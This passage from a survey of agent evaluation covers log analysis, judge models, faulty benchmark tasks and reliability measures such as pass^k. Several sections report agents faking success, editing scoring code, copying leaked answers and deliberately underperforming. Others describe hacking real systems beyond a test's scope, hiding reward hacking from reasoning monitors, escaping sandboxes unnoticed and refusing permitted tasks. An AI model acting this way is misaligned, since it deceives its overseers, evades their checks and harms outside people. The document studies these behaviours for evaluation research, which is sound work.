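The paper concludes that length does not predict success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro took almost the same number of steps, yet one solved far more tasks than the other. It would be fairer to say that length predicts success poorly, because the two models with the shortest runs also had the lowest scores. Within each model, by contrast, failed runs used more tokens than successful ones. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, averaged 2.69 million tokens on failures and 1.63 million on successes. An agent may run for a long time because it is persisting or because it is stuck, and a step count cannot distinguish the two. Kim and colleagues found that models that took more turns did worse on GTA, so the direction of the relationship also varies between benchmarks.

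Agents' responses to failed commands were more informative. Agents read the logs or changed the command 53 per cent of the time in successful runs and 36 per cent in failed runs. They waited and retried more in failed runs.

Of the 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent decided to stop. In 60 of those, it had written a report claiming success. An agent's final check may look careful but test the wrong thing. GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, installed a package for fine-tuning language models, tested it on a toy model and declared the job done, but the paper's actual experiment crashed because a library was missing.

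### How accurate model judges are

Finding planted errors in short logs is a fairly easy test for a judge. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 516 runs on 155 tasks in web search, files and databases, and office software, each labelled a success or a failure. It compared judges that only read the log with judges that could also investigate. For the file, database and office tasks, the harness repeated the recorded actions to restore the final state, and the judge could inspect it with tools. For search tasks, the judge could look things up on the web.

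The results are F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of runs the judge passed that were real successes) and R is recall (the share of real successes that it passed). Access to tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge that only read logs, scored 75.1, so a weaker model with tools sometimes matches or beats a stronger one without them.

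These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passed every run in a set with equal numbers of successes and failures would have an F1 of 67 (precision 50, recall 100). Shi and colleagues describe their file and database runs as balanced, and on the file tasks ten of the thirteen log-only judges scored below 67. The judges all date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. More reasoning did not reliably improve scores, as GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high effort. Allowing more rounds of inspection did improve them, especially when the limit had been low.

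A model judge can be more useful for locating a fault than for deciding whether there is one. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Huawei uses on its own agent platform. A program trims the log to 50,000 characters, keeping more of the steps that look like errors. One call to a judge model then returns a report with rubric scores, the likely failing steps and a root cause. They tested the system on 73 failed runs in which people had marked the faults. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it flagged something in 69 of them, and in those runs it named a step within three positions of 87 of the 105 marked faults. Because all the runs had failed, the experiment does not measure false alarms on good runs. The count of located faults also does not penalise a judge for naming extra steps.

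### Successes reached by breaking procedure

Cao and colleagues used a judge model to find violations among the runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. The judge received the shop's or airline's policy, the task's reference information and the whole transcript. It returned a verdict on each of six criteria and identified the turn at fault. A run still counted as a success only if it met all six: the agent followed the policy, described it accurately, made only true claims about its own actions, reported data that matched what the tools had returned, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions.

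| Agent and domain | τ-bench success | Success without violations | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking under τ-bench's own scoring but lower once violations count. In the airline runs, forbidden actions made up only 24 to 35 per cent of each agent's violations, while false statements about the policy or the data made up 35 to 65 per cent. GPT-5 also repeatedly promised an action after the customer confirmed it, then didn't make the tool call. The all-or-nothing rule treats a misquoted price the same as a forbidden cancellation, so the table is better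 evidence that agents are careless than that they are dangerous.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with it in 94 to 95 per cent of cases. Some of the judge's errors were quibbles over wording, such as "forfeited" where the policy had "non-refundable". This is good evidence that the flagged runs contained real violations, but it does not show how many the judge missed in the runs it passed.

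A second check is weaker. When the judge reported a forbidden or needless action, Cao and colleagues counted the report as confirmed if the run contained any call absent from the reference solution. About 90 per cent of the reports passed. But a legitimate call that the task's author had not foreseen would also have counted as confirmation, and the researchers themselves found τ-bench tasks whose definitions leave out legitimate alternatives.

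### Grading the path or the outcome

The main objection to scoring steps, which is also an argument for end-state checks, is that a grader tied to one route marks agents down for finding other good ones. Anthropic found checks for a set order of tool calls "too rigid" in practice, and advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. In its guide's example, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of a τ²-bench task. It failed the task as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. The airline might disagree, and deciding whether exploiting the loophole was acceptable requires evaluating the agent's path.

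In practice Anthropic grades both. Its sketch for the refund task checks the final records, whether the agent verified the customer's identity and whether it stayed within ten turns, and uses a judge to assess the agent's tone and explanations. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, since an agent that diagnoses the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Mullen and Gunderman (2026) give similar advice from Google in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. They test small observable actions, such as whether an agent asked about the weather searches the web instead of answering from memory. For complex tasks, they warn against requiring a fixed sequence of tools and suggest a judge model. They run these tests alongside end-to-end benchmarks because a change in a benchmark's overall score does not show what caused it.

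The objection is strong against a single reference path but much weaker against constraints, which rule out certain paths and leave the agent free to choose among the rest. ToolSandbox's partial ordering and minefields work this way, as does the criterion in Cao and colleagues' study that actions must follow the policy. For the shop, one rule is enough: the agent must not change a customer's records before a successful identity check. A short program can check the log against this rule. It fails the refund-first run and passes all ten ways of interleaving the refund and the address change, along with any other route that checks identity first.

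Such a program still needs someone to write the rule and a log that records whether the identity check succeeded. It would not detect an agent misquoting the refund policy to the customer, and a judge model is more practical for that. Constraints can also be too strict. A rule against calling any tool before the identity check would fail an agent for looking up the public refund policy while it waited for the customer's postcode.

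## What full logs show about successes and failures

A step grader checks a run against criteria written in advance. Researchers also read logs to answer more open-ended questions, such as why a strong agent scored badly or how it finished so quickly. Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis as systematically tracking and analysing an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a benchmark evaluation. They argue that agent evaluations are not credible without log analysis.

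### Three ways a score can mislead

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from prominent benchmarks and compared their findings with reports from safety organisations. They found cases that contradict each of three assumptions people usually make when they rely on a benchmark score: that it reflects what the agent can do, that the agent can do the same in real use, and that it will do so safely.

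A score can overstate ability when the agent finds the answer instead of working it out, or tampers with the scoring. Some web-browsing agents came across a benchmark's own dataset online, identified it in their reasoning, and copied the answers. On SWE-bench, agents found later versions of the code in the project's version history. Other agents changed the evaluation code to report success. Faults in the test setup or scoring can make a score understate ability. Researchers improved an agent's result on a cybersecurity test by 10 per cent by installing missing Python packages, and a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks led to a 16 per cent underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent may also fail on purpose. OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some wrongly.

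Even an accurate score may not predict how well an agent performs in real use. A METR study found that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests, often because of code quality or the project's conventions. Agents can also do better in real use than on a benchmark. On cybersecurity tasks, they kept improving up to 50 million tokens, so an evaluation that stops them earlier may underestimate them.

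The third danger is harm that the score leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test of web agents by Levy and colleagues in which nearly 40 per cent of the successful tasks involved policy violations. Failures also differ in how much harm they do, but an agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of a code repository both score zero.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge. The agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the agent took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, which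 a count of captured flags would not show.

### Searching thousands of logs

Few teams can read every log, so they usually read a sample and then build a scanner, which is a program or a judge model that searches the rest. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Their agent did unexpectedly badly. When they read some of the low-scoring runs, they found that it had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. They then searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which turned up a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The low score therefore partly reflected what the agent was willing to do, but they couldn't tell from the keyword search how much.

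Dubois and colleagues also suggest looking first at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have taken a shortcut, and at runs that hit a limit, where the task may be badly designed.

How accurate a scanner needs to be depends on the question. Someone looking for runs in which an agent deleted a database can tolerate false alarms, because there will be few hits and a person can check them, but must not miss real cases. Someone who wants to show that a certain habit makes success more likely has to limit both false alarms and missed cases. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend checking how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If agents cheated only in runs that failed, the cheating did not inflate the score.

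A scanner also misses anything in logs it wasn't given. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the AI agent doing the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. UK AISI repeatedly refined its monitor for cheating and still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

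### Errors in half of the airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They had runs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all with the same simple scaffold. To find out whether the tasks themselves were sound, they worked in four stages:

1. They looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5 per cent of the time, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse.
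2. From these they developed a rubric. It blames the benchmark for a failure only if the agent followed the airline's policy and reasonably did what the customer asked, and if a fault in the task best explains the result.
3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to the logs, with the policy and the reference answer to hand.
4. The researchers checked the tasks by hand.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as an upgrade tool that changed a ticket's price but not its cabin.

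Removing the faulty tasks raised average pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five runs, from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Since the faulty tasks made up half the benchmark, the average on them must have been about 1.6 per cent. The corrected figure may be slightly too high, because the search for faulty tasks began with those that hardly any agent could solve. Removing a fair but very hard task by mistake would also have raised the average.

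Checking tasks by hand leaves some room for error. A team at Amazon separately checked the same tasks and flagged 24, of which 20 were also on the first list, so the teams disagreed about nine. Both still concluded that about half the benchmark was unsound, which makes the overall finding fairly secure. The models flagged more sound tasks than the Amazon team did. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also 12 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 and 9 sound ones. Dropping every task that a model flagged would therefore remove many good tasks from the benchmark.

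Even on the sound tasks, pass^5 scores did not measure how often customers persuaded an agent to break policy. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. A judge model flagged runs in which the agent granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade after this pressure, but not runs in which it broke the policy unprompted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo about four times as often.

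τ-bench would normally fail a run with an improper refund, because the refund changes the database, but the score doesn't show what kind of failure it was. An airline would care a lot whether its agent tends to forget a step or to give away money when a customer insists. Kirgis and colleagues expect some agents with good scores to do catastrophically worse with hostile customers. Their 13 tasks with simulated customers are limited evidence for that, and both models in their example are old. But the comparison does show that agents with the same score can have very different weaknesses.

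### The objection that a win is a win

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change to the scaffold or the environment. One objection is that success counts however the agent achieves it, because finding an unforeseen shortcut also shows ability. On this view, evaluators shouldn't prescribe a method, and separate tests can deal with costly actions and persistent weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment.

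The reply is convincing about copied answers, because an agent that finds a solution in a leaked dataset will not find one there for a company's new problem. The reply is weaker when the shortcut would also work in practice, as with the loophole Claude Opus 4.5 found in an airline's policy. Separate tests help with known dangers, but Mythos 5 began to affect outsiders while UK AISI was measuring hacking skill.

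Another objection is that log analysis reintroduces the problems it is meant to solve, because it relies on judge models that also need evaluating, and reading long logs is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising one behaviour in a log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that researchers can learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs. Their airline study only partly supports this answer, since the models found nearly all the faulty tasks but people still had to discard the false alarms.

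### Where failed runs go wrong

Wang and colleagues use logs to trace an error from where it enters a run to the point of failure. They study 95 failed runs from two public collections. In the 88 runs from Who&When, teams of agents tried to answer research questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark, AssistantBench. The other seven come from logs published with MAST, a classification of the ways multi-agent systems fail. Each run is annotated with the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, how that error spread, and whether anything in the log contradicted it.

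The errors that lead to failure tend to occur early. In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18 per cent of the way through, which would be step 9 of a 50-step run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67 per cent of the run. The most common origin was a wrong decision made with adequate information, in 42 per cent of the 95 runs. In 26 per cent, the agent made something up, such as a look-up it had never performed, and in 11 per cent it misread or dropped a result.

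In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72 per cent, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was there before the agent even made the mistake. What happened to the evidence varied:

- In 41 runs, an agent had received it but no agent mentioned it.
- In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.
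- In 7 runs, an agent acted on it, but the run failed anyway.

Ignored evidence thus accounts for 60 of the 68 failed runs, or 88 per cent. This figure can't be generalised to all runs, because the study includes only failures, and an agent that notices and corrects its mistake will often succeed and so be left out. Estimating how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general would require annotating successful runs as well.

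An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run completely removed the error. Typically the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, detected that the team was repeating itself and changed the next action. But it kept the false assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again.

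Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the neglected evidence could have caught the problem in 74 per cent of the runs. They did not rerun any agent with such a judge, so they did not measure how many failures one would prevent.

Claude, a language model, annotated all the runs, with a separate instance reading each log. No one has checked how closely human annotators would agree with it, and Claude rated its confidence as high in only 38 of the 95 runs. An annotator that knows a run failed may also find the contrary evidence more obvious than it was at the time. Both collections date from 2025, and current models may be better than the agents in them at catching their own mistakes. The runs are also of little use for studying damage, because in 92 of the 95 no action touched a shared or outside system.

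### Decisive steps and failure categories

In Who&When, people labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the "decisive step", the step that would have avoided the failure if corrected. Wang and colleagues instead look for the origin, the earliest error that led to the failure. Suppose a team's plan contains a wrong date and an agent later searches for events on that date. The origin is the plan, but a labeller might reasonably call the search decisive, since searching for the right date would have avoided the failure.

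The origin and the decisive step coincide in 40 of the 88 runs. In 37, the origin comes earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a wrong assumption was already in the plan or in the team's list of facts. Fixing only the decisive step in such a run would leave the wrong assumption in place for other agents to use. In the remaining 11 runs, the origin comes after the decisive step. Wang and colleagues examined these by hand and found that in most, the step labelled decisive was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error made the run fail. If they are right, those labels do not meet Who&When's own definition.

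The two methods agree less often on longer runs, coming within one step of each other in 66 per cent of the short runs and 45 per cent of the long ones. People will probably also struggle to label longer runs. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls finding the responsible agent and step by hand "inefficient and unscalable".

MAST's categories describe how a run fails rather than where. They include repeating steps, stopping too early and failing to verify a result. A run can belong to several categories, and runs in the study averaged 2.9. The table compares the more common categories with the origins of the same runs.

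| MAST category | Runs | Most frequent origins |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 49 | Wrong decision 23, fabrication 15, poor coordination 5 |
| No or incomplete verification | 44 | Wrong decision 15, fabrication 14, misread result 8 |
| Incorrect verification | 44 | Wrong decision 16, fabrication 16, poor coordination 6 |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | 43 | Wrong decision 18, fabrication 15, misread result 4 |
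| Repeating steps | 33 | Wrong decision 17, fabrication 7, misread result 6 |
| Stopping too early | 22 | Wrong decision 8, faulty tool or interface 4, fabrication 3 |

A failure's category alone is a poor guide to fixing it. The fix for "incorrect verification", for example, depends on what the verifier should have checked. It should have checked where a made-up fact came from, whereas after a garbled handoff it should have compared the team's task with the user's original request.

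One type of failure fits neither scheme. In 26 of Who&When's 58 runs by Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in 4 of the 25 and another agent, usually the web surfer, in 21. The web surfer may well have made mistakes before the crash, but a method for identifying the agent at fault could score well on these runs by learning to blame the wrong part of the system. The finding about crashes is the most solid in the study because Wang and colleagues identified them with a text search of all 184 runs, without needing Claude's annotation.

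### What written reasoning leaves out

Many of the signs scanners look for, such as an agent considering whether to cheat, appear only in the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. This reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence, and training can make it less complete.

In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google put training pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts that satisfy the grader without doing the task properly) became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with such shortcuts increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model went on mentioning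 shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

This is a serious problem for anyone measuring behaviour from logs. A scanner that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the solutions were getting worse. Even a perfect reader of the reasoning would have seen fewer than two in three shortcuts, down from almost nine in ten. Evaluators can guard against this by also examining the solutions and finding out whether the developer trained the model on its reasoning.

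Models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one experiment, described in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The experiments measured what models can do when instructed and do not show how often they hide anything in ordinary use. But they weaken the inference that a model did not consider something because its log does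 not mention it.

A monitor that reads only a model's actions can still miss escapes. UK AISI also had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The Mythos model was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and its figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

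Even when a log includes written reasoning, that reasoning can be misleading. UK AISI recreated its July incident in simulation, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A reader who trusted the reasoning might have attributed the attacks to an honest misunderstanding.

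### Models that suspect a test

A complete and accurate benchmark log can still be a poor guide to real use if the agent recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

The setup may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, in which error messages exposed a folder path containing the word "benchmark". The people running it discovered this only later. Another reason to keep the inputs in the log is that reading everything the agent received can uncover such clues.

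It is harder to tell whether an agent noticed that it was being tested, because it may not write its suspicion down. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit with tools for reading the model's internal state, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test appears to have influenced a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The judge may be wrong about particular transcripts, and the audits are not ordinary benchmark tasks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that this awareness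 might be more common than the company believed.

These percentages do not measure whether this made the model behave better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual, which would make the results too flattering. A model may also behave worse, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

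Good behaviour is harder to interpret because the same restrained actions in a log can have different causes. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the incident. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how much a situation looks like a test while keeping the task the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.

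## Whether an agent succeeds every time

A log of one run doesn't show whether the agent would get the same result again. Language models usually generate each word partly at random, and a simulated customer may phrase the same request differently each time. Even with the randomness set to zero, small numerical differences on the provider's servers can change the model's output. To measure how much this affects results, the harness resets the environment and runs the same task several times.

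### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 60 per cent success rate has about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5, or 1 − 0.4⁵), but about an 8 per cent chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5, or 0.6⁵).

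The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits code generation, where a programmer can generate several programs, test them and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, with τ-bench because a customer-service agent has to serve every customer correctly, and the shop can't discard the conversations that fail.

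Benchmarks average both measures over their tasks, so neither can be calculated from the overall success rate alone. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success on every task has a pass^5 of 8 per cent, while one that always solves 60 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 60 per cent. Real agents fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 per cent of runs on τ-bench's shop tasks. Its pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent if all the tasks had been equally hard for it, but the measured value was close to 25 per cent.

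Evaluators have to estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n runs. Putting c/n in place of p seems natural, but on average it makes pass^k too high and pass@k too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains this bias for pass@k and gives an estimator without it. Yao and colleagues use the same idea for pass^k:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

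pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If the agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs and k is 4, there are 70 possible sets of four runs, and 15 of those sets contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or about 21 per cent, whereas (6/8)⁴ is about 32 per cent.

### Steady averages and unsteady tasks

Overall scores usually change little when someone repeats a benchmark. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, the success rate over three complete repeats had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. Such small variation is reassuring when comparing averages, but it is little evidence of consistency on individual tasks. If an agent had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding on each of 500 tasks, its average would still have a standard deviation of only about 2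 percentage points.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows that an average score can hide inconsistent results. A Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time. Scores were higher on some tasks than in the originally recorded run and lower on others, so the average hardly changed.

Models with the same average success rate can also differ in how consistently they succeed. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each. Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash both succeeded in about 59 per cent of runs, but pass^3 was 50.7 per cent for Qwen and 42.5 per cent for Gemini. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ²-bench in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate to separate consistency from ability. That ratio would be 0.86 for Qwen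 and 0.72 for Gemini.

In many of the cockpit failures, the model missed steps it was able to perform. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in another run of the same task by the same model.

Better models may improve mainly by succeeding more consistently on cases that weaker models already solve sometimes. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, at finding the causes of faults, with three runs per case. Using Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36 per cent to 7–8 per cent. Other failures recur across attempts. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests analysis in several stages, 11 of 13 agents showed such repeated failures on one type of task, where their pass^3 (the share of tasks solved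 in all three attempts) was zero.

### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, covers online retail, travel bookings, car insurance, IT support at a bank, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. Every run starts with a fresh copy of the databases and a simulated customer. A program compares the final records with the expected ones, and a run fails if any change is wrong, missing or unnecessary. For 30 tasks, the agent's last message must also meet certain requirements.

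| Model | Average success per run | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 440 (87%) | 82 (16%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 (89%) | 38 (7%) |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have average success rates too close to separate, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ even more. Someone who can check each result and discard the failures might prefer Kimi-K3, which passed almost every task at least once. For unsupervised work on customer records, GPT-6 Astra looks better, provided its operator finds out which tasks it can't do. It failed 147 tasks on every attempt, and at least 116 of those were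 possible, because Kimi-K3 passed them at least once.

The table counts tasks because the published pass^20 scores are hard to compare. Li and colleagues describe them as (c/20)²⁰ averaged over tasks, so a task passed 19 times out of 20 earns 36 per cent credit. GPT-5.4 scores 30.6 per cent on that basis, although it passed only 25 per cent of tasks every time. The published score for Opus 5, however, exactly equals the share of tasks it passed every time.

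Even 20 successes in a row do not show that an agent will succeed every time. An agent with an 86 per cent chance of success on each run would still pass all 20 about 5 per cent of the time.

Such a strict measure also magnifies faults in the test setup. If a fault spoiled 5 per cent of runs, 64 per cent of 20-run sets would contain at least one spoiled run. The simulated customer in Thinkingbox, played by GPT-5.4-mini, sometimes invents facts. In an audit of 1,000 conversations per model, two judge models flagged about 53 such replies when GPT-5.4 was the agent and 9 when Opus 5 was. Some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency may therefore come from the simulated customer, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked, and an invented fact does not necessarily make a run fail. Li and colleagues also count technical errors, such as a failed call to the model provider,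 as failures.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Pass^k mixes ability with consistency and measures only outcomes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates ability from consistency. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, it divides reliability into four parts and uses twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Part | Measures | Method |
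|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used | Repeat each task under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the disturbance by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent after each run how confident it is, then compare that with the result |
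| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | Have a judge model look for broken rules and errors and rate how serious they are |

The Brier score reflects both an agent's calibration and its discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. An agent with good discrimination is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

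Outcome consistency is:

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. With five runs, a task contributes 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that always fails gets the maximum score because Rabanser and colleagues want to measure consistency separately from ability.

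To compare the order of actions, they take every pair of runs of a task and find the Levenshtein distance, L. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence of actions into the other. They divide it by the length of the longer sequence, average over all pairs and tasks, and subtract the result from 1:

C_seq = 1 − mean of L(aᵢ, aⱼ) / max(|aᵢ|, |aⱼ|)

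In the invented shop, turning the compliant run into the other one means moving its two identity steps from the front to just after the refund, which takes two deletions and two insertions. Both runs have eight steps, so their similarity is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. A companion measure ignores order and compares how often each kind of action occurs. These runs get a perfect 1 on it because they consist of the same steps. Neither measure depends on whether a sequence is acceptable, so an agent that issued the refund before checking identity in every run would score 1 on both.

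The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three parts. If an agent caused harm of the highest severity in 1 per cent of its runs, its safety score would be 0.99, and averaging it with the other scores would hide the danger. They prefer to treat safety as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere cannot offset.

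#### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The latest were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier review had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, with randomness set to zero for models that allow it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, or injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.

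Accuracy rose steadily over the two years on both τ-bench and GAIA. Reliability rose less, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. From run to run, agents were much more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

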